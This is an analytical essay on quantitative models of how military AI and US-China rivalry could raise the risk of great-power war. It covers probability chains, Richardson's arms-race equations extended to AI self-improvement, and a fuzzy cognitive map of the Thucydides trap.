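Rivals watch this and feel less safe. Armies elsewhere have shifted spending to autonomous weapons and defences against drones. If leaders conclude that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons win wars, they have a reason to out-produce their rivals.

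Kempkey and colleagues give three reasons why such a race could end in war. Weapons that favour the attacker reward striking first, faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and arms races have coincided with war most often between established rivals, which the United States and China are. They also take three objections seriously. Cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks very expensive in Ukraine, which favours the defender. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, argues that spending on it is far too low to count as an arms race. Some of the investment would probably have happened without any war to learn from.

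Small wars, like the race between AI developers, may create pressure to deploy AI before it is safe, if safety work takes time or reduces performance. But a government at war might prefer predictable weapons, since a failure in battle can be disastrous. Kempkey and colleagues are unsure whether small wars add much to the pressure that ordinary competition already creates. They connect this step to loss of control over AI, and they think even a rough formula for loss of control would give false precision.

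| Step | Judgement of Kempkey and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Small wars speed up the development and spread of military AI | "close to certain" |
| Arms racing intensifies | likely |
| Great-power war becomes more probable as a result | plausible but uncertain, "possibly modest" |
| Governments deploy unsafe AI under pressure | "plausible but highly conditional" |

Kempkey and colleagues adopted the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use for words like these. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a range for each of the yardstick's seven terms. For example, "likely or probable" means about 55–75%, and "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. The chapter on terrorism uses only these terms, but the one on great-power war relies heavily on "somewhat likely", which is not among them. Under the UK Government's *PHIA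 Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who use other wording should explain what it means. Kempkey and colleagues say only that near-term judgements are generally one step lower than later ones, so that "likely" becomes "somewhat likely". The yardstick's next step below "likely" is "realistic possibility", so a reader cannot tell whether "somewhat likely" is above or below 50%.

A larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the percentages describe confidence in a direction. If a rise in the escalation rate is "likely", there is a 55–75% chance that the rate will go up, perhaps only slightly. That figure can't be used in the formula because it doesn't give the size of the change. Directions alone determine whether the product rises or falls only if every factor moves the same way. If three such judgements were independent and each had a 65% chance of being right, all three would be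 right 27% of the time. If any were wrong, the outcome might depend on the sizes of the changes, which the paper doesn't estimate.

### Five shared causes

Five variables turn up in both models:

| Variable | What it affects in Model A | What it affects in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | De-escalation | Instability effect |
| Time available for decisions | Escalation | Escalation from crisis to war |
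| Great powers' perception of threat | Involvement | Instability effect |
| Spread of AI capability | Conflict rate | Instability effect |
| Erosion of norms | Involvement and escalation | Instability effect |

Kempkey and colleagues call these the highest priorities for research and policy, because a change in one would affect several pathways. This is a reasonable starting point, though a variable can appear in every pathway and still have little effect. In the second row, AI's speed affects a factor of Model B that the paper takes as given, so its assessment of the model omits that effect.

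The paper treats the pathways separately, which it says "cuts both ways". One error is to miss how they reinforce each other. Suppose the spread of AI raises the probabilities of involvement and escalation each by half. The risk then rises to 2.25 times its old level (1.5 × 1.5), because the probabilities multiply. Studying each change alone and adding the results would show the risk only doubling.

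The opposite error is to count a shared cause twice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that military AI spreads widely. If it does, each of two pathways has a separate 50% chance of leading to war, and if it doesn't, neither can. Each pathway then has a 10% chance of leading to war. Treating them as independent gives a 19% chance of at least one war, but the correct figure is 15%, because both depend on military AI spreading. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, recommend calculating shared steps directly instead of combining the totals of the paths that contain them. Kempkey and colleagues list the shared causes but do not estimate which error is bigger.

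### Adding the return arrow

In both formulas, small wars affect the risk of great-power war, with no feedback in the other direction. The conflict rate in Model A is exogenous. In the text, however, Kempkey and colleagues judge that the arms-race pathway is "somewhat likely" to raise the conflict rate, and they write that belief in a decisive AI advantage makes small wars more likely. They describe a reinforcing loop, in which small wars spread military AI and military AI leads to more small wars, but they leave it out of their equations.

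Invented numbers can show what difference it makes. Suppose a round lasts several years and the first one contains 10 small wars. Great powers take opposing sides in 30% of them, 10% of those cases escalate into confrontations, and de-escalation fails in 10% of the confrontations. The product is 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 great-power wars per round, or roughly a 3% chance of one.

Suppose that every small war with great powers on both sides leads to one extra small war in the next round, because fighters and weapons move on to other conflicts. The effect might last for only one round, or it might add one war to every later round if the weapons and skills stay in circulation.

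| Round | No return arrow | Effect lasts one round | Effect is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| Total | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.271 |

If the effect is temporary, the risk rises by a little over 40% and then levels off. If it is permanent, the risk grows by 30% every round, which could not go on forever. Both columns use the same four original judgements, but the calculation also needs a number for the strength of the return effect and an assumption about how long it lasts, as does the time-slicing described for MTAIR.

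The loop also changes which policy looks best. In the plain formula, halving any factor halves the risk, so halving great-power involvement reduces it as much as halving the failures of diplomacy. With the temporary effect, halving the failures of diplomacy still cuts the long-run risk by 50%, but halving involvement cuts it by 59%, because fewer small wars follow.

A balancing loop could cancel these effects. Kempkey and colleagues credit the Cold War's peaceful outcome partly to communication channels that the superpowers built over decades of crises. If similar experience lowered the failure rate of de-escalation from 10% to 7%, the long-run risk in the middle column would return to 0.03. They worry, however, that AI-enabled conflict may move too fast for such channels to work.

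### A pathway without numbers

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a shorter chain that starts with AI. A race to develop AI heightens tension between states, and the tension leads to a war that almost any event could trigger. Chin assigned no probabilities and covered one scenario for each of six risks.

Chin classifies the geopolitical risk as "non-linear", a label for risks that tend to involve feedback loops and cascading failures. Chin recommends analysing such risks with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety method designed for interacting parts. But the pathway is a one-way flowchart with no arrow from tension back to the race, even though Chin introduces the risk by writing that countries are racing to get ahead of their geopolitical rivals. That makes rivalry a cause of the race as well as a result.

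Chin concludes that managing this risk has less to do with AI development than with relations between states. But even the one-way chain, in which the race causes the tension, gives some reason to slow the race. Adding the missing arrow from tension back to the race makes AI policy and diplomacy hard to separate, as with the treaty in the time-sliced model.

### Why modellers still use chains

Like a Bayesian network, a chain is attractive mainly because experts can judge one step at a time. An expert on alliances can judge how often great powers intervene without having a view on AI or nuclear command. Murray and colleagues, who model AI-enabled cyberattacks, keep splitting a step until they think an expert can estimate it. They stop when further splitting would do more harm than good, for instance because experts would start to imagine different mechanisms and their answers would no longer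 describe one coherent event.

A chain of probabilities is also easy to check. Murray and colleagues sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This was one person in a field with many recorded attacks, and a false figure for great-power escalation would be much harder to spot. Still, a reader who disagrees with Kempkey and colleagues can say which factor they dispute, which is difficult with a single overall estimate.

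Adding feedback also means estimating more numbers by judgement, as in the MTAIR example. Jackson and colleagues report that 22 AI risk specialists at a workshop doubted that the available data justified more complex models. Simpler models may give more stable results.

The time horizon probably matters most. Murray and colleagues chose a static model partly because they were forecasting a single year, and they don't claim that their method suits diffuse risks that cascade over time. In the invented example, all three columns agree in the first round, so a chain is a fair approximation until the return effect begins. Kempkey and colleagues look further ahead, to a period in which AI has spread to smaller states and armed groups. Jackson and colleagues mention one alternative, keeping the model static but revising it often. Re-estimating the conflict rate after every round would add the feedback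 manually, although the workshop's participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

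## Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker physicist known for his work on the mathematics of weather. While serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, he began to describe the causes of war in equations. His model of an arms race is a feedback loop in which each of two rival countries builds up weapons in response to the other's. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares the model's influence on the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves on economics.

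dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Each equation has three terms:

- Reaction (ky and lx): each country arms faster the more weapons its rival has.
- Fatigue (−ax and −by): weapons cost money and effort to keep up, so a large arsenal slows its own growth.
- Grievance (g and h): a country with a grudge arms even if its rival has no weapons. The term is negative for a contented country.

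The reaction terms form a reinforcing loop that runs through both countries, while each fatigue term forms a balancing loop inside one country. If both countries scrapped all their weapons but kept their grievances, x and y would be zero but dx/dt would equal g, so rearmament would begin at once. Richardson concluded that disarmament without satisfaction cannot last.

### When a race settles down

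At equilibrium neither level changes, so ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving these gives the equilibrium levels:

x* = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl) and y* = (lg + ah) ÷ (ab − kl)

The race is stable if arms levels return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Let X and Y be the distances of the two sides' arms levels from equilibrium. The grievance terms cancel out, leaving dX/dt = −aX + kY and dY/dt = lX − bY.

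Some disturbances grow or shrink without changing their proportions, so that X = ue^(λt) and Y = we^(λt). The number λ is an eigenvalue, the rate at which such a disturbance grows (if λ is positive) or dies away (if it is negative). Substituting these expressions gives (λ + a)u = kw and (λ + b)w = lu. Multiplying the two equations together removes u and w:

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

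This equation has two real solutions, the eigenvalues, and every disturbance is a mixture of the two corresponding patterns. The eigenvalues add up to −(a + b), the trace of the system, and their product is ab − kl, the determinant. The trace is always negative, so at least one eigenvalue is negative. If ab > kl, the determinant is positive, so the other eigenvalue is also negative, every disturbance dies away, and the race is stable. If ab < kl, the determinant is negative, so the other eigenvalue is positive and part of the disturbance grows.

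If country 2 permanently adds one unit of arms, country 1 eventually adds k/a units in response. Country 2 then adds l/b units for each of those, so its original unit leads it to add another kl/(ab) units. The stability condition requires this number to be less than one, so that each round of additions is smaller than the last and the race settles down.

Suppose both countries have fatigue of 0.3 per year, a reaction coefficient of 0.2 and a grievance of 1. Both settle at 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.2) = 10. The eigenvalues are −0.1, for disturbances that affect both countries equally, and −0.5, for differences between them. Differences therefore fade five times as fast as a shared build-up. If the reaction coefficient rises to 0.35, the eigenvalues become +0.05 and −0.65, and the two countries grow together without limit. Starting from no arms at all, each country's level is:

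| Year | k = 0.20 | k = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 34.4 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 224 |

After two years an observer could hardly tell the stable race from the unstable one.

Smith notes that a race among three countries can also be unstable even if each pair would be stable alone. Each of three identical countries with k = 0.2 reacts to two rivals, so a shared build-up grows at 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 a year.

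Goodwill does not guarantee peace either. If k = 0.35 and both grievances are −1, there is an unstable equilibrium at 20. Two contented countries that start just above 20 keep arming, while two that start just below it disarm. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g or h) is really defensiveness (k or l). The distinction matters for policy because settling a grievance moves the equilibrium but does not affect whether it is stable.

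### Slow reactions

Governments need time to gather intelligence, debate budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, delayed both reaction and fatigue by a time τ. They proved that a race with ab > kl is then stable only if τ is shorter than

π × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] ÷ [4(ab − kl)]

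In the stable example, this limit is about 3.1 years. With a longer delay, each country keeps arming after the reason has passed and then cuts back too far, and the swings grow larger over time. Faria and Martynyuk also corrected an earlier result by Hill, who had put the limit three times too high.

Their result depends on governments responding as slowly to their own costs as to foreign weapons. If a government responds to its own costs immediately and only its response to the rival is delayed, the delay slows the adjustment but cannot destabilise a race with ab > kl. This difference could matter a great deal for AI, because a data centre takes years to build but its owner notices the costs immediately.

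### The equations against the data

Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of two opposing alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. He assumed that the alliances had equal coefficients, which let him add the two equations. The yearly increase in total spending should then lie on a straight line when plotted against the total.

| Year | France and Russia (£ million) | Germany and Austria-Hungary (£ million) | Total (£ million) |
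|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 |

The four yearly increases lay almost exactly on a line, which Richardson called a "marvelously good fit". The line's slope, an estimate of k − a, was about 0.73 per year, so the race was unstable. The line implied that spending would have held steady at about £195 million. Spending in 1909 was £199 million, and Richardson concluded that this small excess was enough to start the race.

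The fit rests on only four data points, and it is worse for the separate budgets than for the total. If the coefficients were equal, the difference in spending between the alliances should approach a fixed value, changing less each year. Instead, the lead of France and Russia grew by more each year, from £31 million in 1909 to £51 million in 1912, and then shrank to £44 million when Germany's budget jumped by 40%. At the very least, the assumption of equal coefficients looks wrong.

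Even a perfect fit would not prove that the alliances were reacting to each other. As Smith explains, spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both countries fear a third.

Later researchers estimated the two equations separately to see whether one country's arms helped predict the other's. Smith concludes that evidence of stable relationships of this kind is only limited. Military spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 showed some of the stronger signs of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

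The results also depend heavily on how arms levels are measured. Researchers have used military spending, its share of national income and the number of warheads, and even the exchange rate used to compare spending can change the result. With so many choices, a researcher can keep trying options until one confirms what they already believed. AI can be measured in at least as many ways. For example, the US lead over China looks modest in months of model progress but enormous in chips.

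### Do states react mechanically?

Richardson knew that his equations left out deliberation, and described them as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Critics such as the political scientist Dieter Senghaas doubted that states react to each other much, and thought domestic forces mostly drove national arms policy.

One reply is to derive the reactions from rational choice. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) models each country as dividing its income between consumption and weapons to maximise its welfare over time. If the countries are short-sighted, the race has a stable equilibrium, much as in Richardson's model. If they predict the rival's future arsenal from current arms levels and growth rates, and invest accordingly, stability is no longer certain. Stopping to think therefore does not necessarily calm a race,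 because a government that extrapolates its rival's growth also reacts to weapons it expects the rival to build.

The coefficients are another weak point, since fear and fatigue change with governments and technologies. Faria and Martynyuk let all four vary over time and looked for conditions under which the race still stabilises. This makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because changing coefficients can fit almost any history. Smith reports that economists tend to treat the equations, like supply and demand, as a way to organise thinking rather than as exact laws. That seems the most defensible use, though it gives up much of their predictive value.

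### An arms race is not a war

The model does not include a decision to use force. Richardson thought that runaway growth could end in war, but Smith points out that it could in principle end in bankruptcy. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito added the missing step by modelling the war itself. In their equations, a country's missile stock falls as it fires and as enemy missiles destroy what remains, while casualties rise with the number of missiles aimed at its cities. An attacker that targets both missiles and cities starts with the enemy's missiles, then switches once to cities. Each government can work out in advance how such a war would end, and the predicted outcome determines whether starting one looks worthwhile.

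In a simplified version with invented numbers, each attacking missile destroys half an enemy missile on average, and a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If both sides have 150, a first strike leaves the victim with 75, too few to deter. If both have 250, it leaves 125, which is enough. War therefore becomes less likely if both sides arm from 150 to 250, and more likely if they disarm back to 150. But if one side reaches 400 while the other stays at 250, a first strike by the larger side leaves only 50, and deterrence fails.

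In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) reached the same general conclusion, that both arms races and disarmament can lead to war or to peace, depending on where each side starts and finishes. Stability in Richardson's sense is therefore separate from deterrence. A race that settled at 150 missiles on each side would be stable by his definition but still dangerous.

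They also found that a race in quality can make a crisis more dangerous. In the simplified version, if each missile destroys 0.8 enemy missiles instead of 0.5, the two sides need 500 each for mutual deterrence instead of 200. If each destroys one or more, mutual deterrence is impossible when both sides have the same number of missiles. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, which would have this effect even if neither side built more missiles.

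*Arms Races and War Initiation*, a 1986 reply, tested how far these conclusions depend on the model used. Most of the alternative models suggest that arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace, and that mutual disarmament to moderate levels would not make war more likely. In at least one, mutual deterrence may be impossible at any level of arms. However, near-total disarmament remains dangerous if security depends on the ability to retaliate.

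### From weapons to AI capability

If x and y stand for AI capability, each country still reacts to the other, but the terms change, most clearly the fatigue term. A warship costs money every year and earns none, whereas AI brings in revenue from customers. If this revenue offsets 0.12 of the 0.3 fatigue coefficient, the remaining 0.18 is less than the reaction coefficient of 0.2, so the stable race becomes unstable even though neither government is more afraid.

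Civilian use also takes chips that could go to the race. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a developer's computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline, customers get 45%, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. Revenue from customers can pay for more chips later, but a chip that serves customers today is not available for research.

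Trade is harder to classify. Richardson sometimes measured x as a country's military budget minus its exports to the rival, counting trade as cooperation. Selling Nvidia chips to China would lower x on this measure, but it would also raise y, because the buyer can use the chips to build AI.

Unlike warships, knowledge also spreads through publications, copying and staff who change jobs. The effect of this spillover on stability depends on whether it is tied to the rival's level or to the gap between the two countries. If it is proportional to the rival's level, it adds to k. Researchers could not then distinguish fear from copying using data on progress alone, although reassurance might reduce fear and secrecy might reduce copying.

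Gan makes the spillover proportional to the gap. The follower's capability F_B grows through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, whose capability is F:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The second term applies only while the follower is behind. Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. A follower that starts six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress this way, but it needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because diffusion fades as the gap closes. (Gan fitted these numbers to a scenario and did not estimate them from data.)

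Richardson considered a similar form for the fear term, in which each country reacts to the difference between its rival's arms and its own. He showed that such a race is always stable and rejected the form because arms races do occur. A spillover that depends on the gap between the two countries likewise narrows that gap but does not cause runaway growth.

AI capability is also easier to hide than a fleet. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal systems become visible to rivals only on deployment. A longer lag between development and deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before rivals can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. In Richardson's terms, each side reacts to an old value of its rival's capability, and a side that knows this has a reason to lengthen the delay.

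### Adding self-improvement

Missiles do not design better missiles, but AI can help with AI research. The simplest way to represent this is one extra term, in which s is the amount that each unit of capability adds to its own growth per year:

dx/dt = ky − ax + sx + g

The new term has the opposite sign to fatigue and acts on the same variable, so it reduces a to a − s. With the same term in both equations, the determinant becomes (a − s)(b − s) − kl. For two identical countries, the race is stable only if k + s is less than a. With fatigue at 0.3 and a grievance of 1:

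| Case | k | s | Growth rate of a shared disturbance (k + s − a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, no rival | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 | Settles at 6.7 |
| Two rivals, no self-improvement | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | Both settle at 10 |
| Two rivals with self-improvement | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 | Both grow without limit |

Self-improvement and rivalry are together strong enough to cause runaway growth, though neither is alone. A researcher who studied only one country's laboratories, or the rivalry without the technology, would wrongly conclude that the system was stable.

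Self-improvement in country 1 alone makes the race unstable once s exceeds about 0.17. Country 2 then grows without limit too, because it reacts to country 1. If both countries have self-improvement, they accelerate together once s exceeds 0.1. A small lead shrinks if s is below a + k, which is 0.5 here, and grows if s is above it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar result by studying research itself. Burtsev divides the gain an AI improvement brings to later research by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If this ratio is above one, improvements build on each other from one generation of AI to the next. When several organisations or countries learn from each other, the whole network can cross that threshold even though each member is below it. Shared knowledge rather than fear links Burtsev's actors, but a spillover that follows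 the rival's level has the same effect in the equations as a reaction coefficient.

In Burtsev's model, progress also becomes harder as AI nears the limits of a research approach, so growth might not continue indefinitely. In the reference case, the difficulty doubles by halfway to the limit and is five times its starting value at 80%. In Richardson's terms, a rises with x until the race is stable again, unless a scientific breakthrough moves the limit. The equations with a constant s can therefore be used to predict whether a runaway starts, but not how far it goes.

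The outcome of a race can depend as much on where it starts as on the coefficients. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model attackers and defenders in cyberspace. The attackers can be states or criminals. An attacker's capability grows in proportion to its current level, but more slowly when the defender has removed more weaknesses. A more capable attacker also finds new weaknesses. The determinant is negative, and a boundary separates starting points from which the defender contains the attacker from those that lead to runaway growth. Starting early can therefore let a defender succeed where it would otherwise fail, even with the same coefficients. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers only for illustration, so the model does not show which side of the boundary a real contest is on.

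For AI, s is the hardest value to obtain. The speed of progress is not enough to determine it, because more chips and researchers can also speed up progress, and a runaway can start slowly, as in the first two years of the unstable example. Burtsev argues that tests of AI on engineering and research tasks measure parts of the loop, but not how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. Measuring that would mean following improvements through several generations of models, and much of the data would have to come from the companies that are racing.

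## A fuzzy cognitive map of US-China conflict

Richardson's equations describe an arms race with two variables and a few coefficients. Explanations of why great powers go to war usually involve many more factors, including honour, alliances, trade and public opinion. A fuzzy cognitive map can include these even though nobody has good measurements of most of them. It is a graph of causes and effects that can contain loops, and each arrow has a strength from −1 to 1. The modeller runs it step by step until it settles. The engineer Bart Kosko published the first one in 1986, based on a newspaper article by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East.

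Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, used a fuzzy cognitive map to model the risk of war between the United States and China. Their map leaves out AI but represents the rivalry between the two countries as a set of loops.

### How a map runs

Each factor in the map has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). These values are degrees and not probabilities, so 0.3 for fear means mild fear, not a 30% chance of fear. The strengths of the arrows form the edge matrix E. The number in row i and column j is the effect of factor i on factor j, and it is negative if the first factor reduces the second. If C(t) is the list of all the factors' values at step t, the next list is:

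C(t+1) = Φ(C(t)E)

To update a factor, the modeller multiplies the current value of each of its causes by the strength of the arrow from that cause and adds the results. The function Φ then turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is a threshold at zero, which switches the factor on (1) if the total is positive and off (0) otherwise. Smoother functions let a factor be partly on. All factors update at the same time.

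An on-off map has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually return to one it has been in before, and from then on it repeats itself. It repeats either a single state, called a fixed point, or a sequence of states, called a limit cycle. Osoba and Kosko treat the fixed point or limit cycle as the prediction for any starting state that leads to it. Their introductory example has a limit cycle of four steps: a shark appears, a pod of dolphins flees, the dolphins tire and rest, and the resting dolphins attract a shark.

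To test a policy, the modeller clamps a factor, which means holding it on or off regardless of its causes. A factor with no arrows leading to it stays on only if clamped, because its total input is zero and it would otherwise switch off after one step.

The update rule works for any matrix, so loops don't cause the problems they cause in a Bayesian network. But a map can only show whether a given starting point leads to war or peace, not how likely war is. It is also hard to run backwards, so Osoba and Kosko had to try all the conditions to find out which ones lead to war.

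### Combining experts

Combining experts' causal graphs can create a loop even when none of the experts sees one. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) gives an example with four variables. One expert believes A causes B and C causes D. The other believes B causes C and D causes A. Neither graph has a loop, and neither expert has denied any of the other's arrows, but the combined graph runs from A to B to C to D and back to A.

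This could easily happen with AI. A strategy expert might say that American progress in AI alarms China and that Chinese progress alarms the United States. A budget expert might say that alarm in each country speeds up that country's progress. Together, these two one-way accounts describe an arms race.

Voting on each arrow does not prevent loops either. Suppose three experts draw the chains A→B→C, B→C→A and C→A→B. The arrows A→B, B→C and C→A each get two of the three votes, and together they form a loop.

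Averaging the experts' probabilities creates a different problem. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) illustrates it with an aid agency that consults experts about famine. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent, but one gives each a 20% chance and the other gives each 60% (invented numbers). The averages are 40% for drought, 40% for instability and 20% for both together. If the two were independent, the last figure would be 16%, so the averages imply a connection that both experts reject. Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the arrows before the probabilities. But they also proved, as Friedenberg and Halpern report, that no method of combining causal models can meet all of a set of seemingly desirable conditions.

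To combine experts' fuzzy maps, the modeller averages their matrices, giving more weight to more credible experts and adding zeros for any factor that an expert left out. The averaged entries stay between −1 and 1, so the result is always another fuzzy map. Experts only need to supply the sign of each arrow, which they find much easier to judge than its strength. If three of four equally weighted experts draw a positive arrow and the fourth draws none, the average is 0.75.

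Averaging the experts' maps guarantees a usable map but not an accurate one. An expert who never considered a factor is counted as having judged that it has no effect. If one expert gives an arrow a strength of 0.6 and another gives it −0.6, the average is zero, as if both saw no effect. Osoba and Kosko show that the average converges as the number of experts grows, provided that they resemble a random sample. It converges to the average belief among such experts, which may still be wrong.

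### The Thucydides trap as a matrix

The political scientist Graham Allison argues that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He calls this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. Allison counts 16 such rivalries since the fifteenth century, 12 of which ended in war.

Osoba and Kosko turned Allison's 2017 book on the United States and China into a map of 17 factors and 24 arrows. The map centres on Thucydides' three motives for war: interest, fear and honour.

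| Factor | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Fear | US and Chinese military posture (+0.65 each), war (+0.3) |
| US military posture | Fear (+0.65) |
| Chinese military posture | Fear (+0.65) |
| Sense of entitlement or honour | US and Chinese public resentment (+0.65 each), war (+0.3) |
| US public resentment | Entitlement (+0.65) |
| Chinese public resentment | Entitlement (+0.65) |
| Clash of national interests | War (+0.3) |
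| US economic dominance | Clash of interests (+0.65) |
| Chinese economic dominance | Clash of interests (+0.65) |
| Friction between alliances | Clash of interests (+0.2), war (+0.17) |
| Military momentum | War (+0.17) |
| War | War (+0.2) |
| Geographical distance | Fear (−0.12), war (−0.2) |
| Nuclear weapons | War (−0.2) |
| Shared culture | War (−0.1) |
| Diplomacy | Entitlement (−0.12) |
| Economic interdependence | US and Chinese economic dominance (−0.12 each) |

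The map has five loops, all reinforcing. Fear forms one with each country's military posture, entitlement forms one with each public's resentment, and war forms one with itself. The map has no equivalent of Richardson's fatigue term. War affects only its own continuation, so it never exhausts either country or turns either public against the war.

Osoba and Kosko list passages from Allison's book that support most of the arrows. For example, they support the arrow from posture to fear with a passage on how one country's defensive measures can frighten another. But they give no passage for the arrows from fear back to posture or from entitlement back to resentment, and they base the arrow from war to itself on an assumption that wars tend to continue. These arrows are all reasonable, but the map would have no loops without them, so its feedback comes more from Osoba and Kosko's judgement than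 from the text they cite.

### Fear and military posture, step by step

Osoba and Kosko also tried a simplified version of the matrix, in which every positive strength becomes 1 and every negative one becomes −1. This version is easy to run by hand. With only fear and US military posture, each factor's next value is the other's current value:

| Step | Posture on once: fear | Posture on once: posture | Posture held on: fear | Posture held on: posture |
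|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If posture is on only at the start, posture and fear alternate indefinitely in a two-step limit cycle. This alternation is a product of the update rule, not a forecast, because an armed force does not disappear after one step. If the modeller holds posture on, fear turns on too and both stay on, which is a fixed point. If both start off, they stay off, so the loop can sustain a confrontation but cannot start one.

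Adding the Chinese posture makes this an arms race. With the US posture held on, fear switches on at step 1 and the Chinese posture at step 2. The map has one fear factor for both countries, so it cannot represent a case in which only China is afraid.

Adding war makes the result more extreme. If the US posture is on for a single step and nothing else is active, fear switches on at step 1 and war at step 2, and war then keeps itself on permanently. In Richardson's equations, a disturbance dies away if the reactions are weak enough, but here the threshold is zero, so a single arrow of strength 0.01 has the same effect as one of strength 1.

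### Why most scenarios end in war

Osoba and Kosko first tested a case that resembles Allison's trap. In this case, the United States has a strong military posture, China is economically dominant or becoming so, and the American public resents China. The two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and diplomatic channels are strong. The map settled in four steps at a fixed point that included war. China's economic rise led to a clash of interests. The US posture led to fear and then to a stronger Chinese posture, and American resentment led to entitlement and then to Chinese resentment.

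They then ran every combination of clamped factors. About 80% ended in some form of war. The peaceful share was 19.3% with the original strengths and 14.7% with the simplified ones. Peaceful scenarios tended to include great distance, nuclear weapons, shared culture, diplomacy and economic interdependence.

The 14.7% can be reproduced by letting each of the 16 factors other than war either be held on or start off and follow its causes, with a threshold at zero. Of the resulting 65,536 scenarios, 9,664 stay peaceful. In this version, war switches on whenever its active causes outnumber its active restraints. War has five possible causes besides itself (fear, entitlement, clashing interests, alliance friction and military momentum) but only three direct restraints (distance, nuclear weapons and shared culture).

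| Direct restraints held on | Scenarios that stay peaceful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 2.6% |
| Two | 18.3% |
| All three | 55.4% |

So the high share of wars largely reflects how many factors of each kind the map contains. Osoba and Kosko stress that 80% is not the probability of war, because they counted all scenarios as equally likely when some are clearly more likely than others. For instance, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an ocean lies between them. If distance and nuclear weapons are switched on in every scenario, the peaceful share rises from 14.7% to 38%.

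The same calculation shows that economic interdependence, one of the five peaceful factors, has no effect. It is on in exactly 50% of the peaceful scenarios, as it would be by chance, while distance is on in 86%, nuclear weapons and shared culture in 77% each, and diplomacy in 58%. Its arrows lead only to the two economic dominance factors. If the modeller holds these on, interdependence cannot lower them, and if the modeller doesn't, they are already off. Even with a smoother function the effect would be small. Osoba and Kosko prove that influence along a path is proportional to the product of its arrows' strengths, which here is −0.12 × 0.65 × 0.3, or about −0.02 for each country's dominance, compared with a direct effect of −0.1 for shared culture.

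Osoba and Kosko take the similarity between 19.3% and 14.7% as evidence that the exact strengths don't matter much. This is less convincing because the peaceful share depends heavily on the threshold, a modelling choice that has nothing to do with China or the United States. With the original strengths and the same threshold of zero, fewer than 1% of scenarios stay peaceful, because a single cause such as fear (0.3) then outweighs any single restraint. With a threshold of 0.5, about 23% do. The 19.3% must therefore come from some other rule, which the paper does not specify.

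The test case also contains a discrepancy. Osoba and Kosko report that switching on shared culture prevented war, as did switching off either the US military posture or China's economic dominance. Changes to diplomacy or distance did not. In the simplified version, most of these results are easy to follow. Diplomacy cancels entitlement, which leaves fear and clashing interests against nuclear weapons, or two against one. Shared culture adds a second restraint, and the resulting total of zero leaves war off. But distance should work at least as well as shared culture, because it restrains war at least as strongly in both versions of the matrix and also reduces fear. Either the matrix or the description of this result seems to contain an error.

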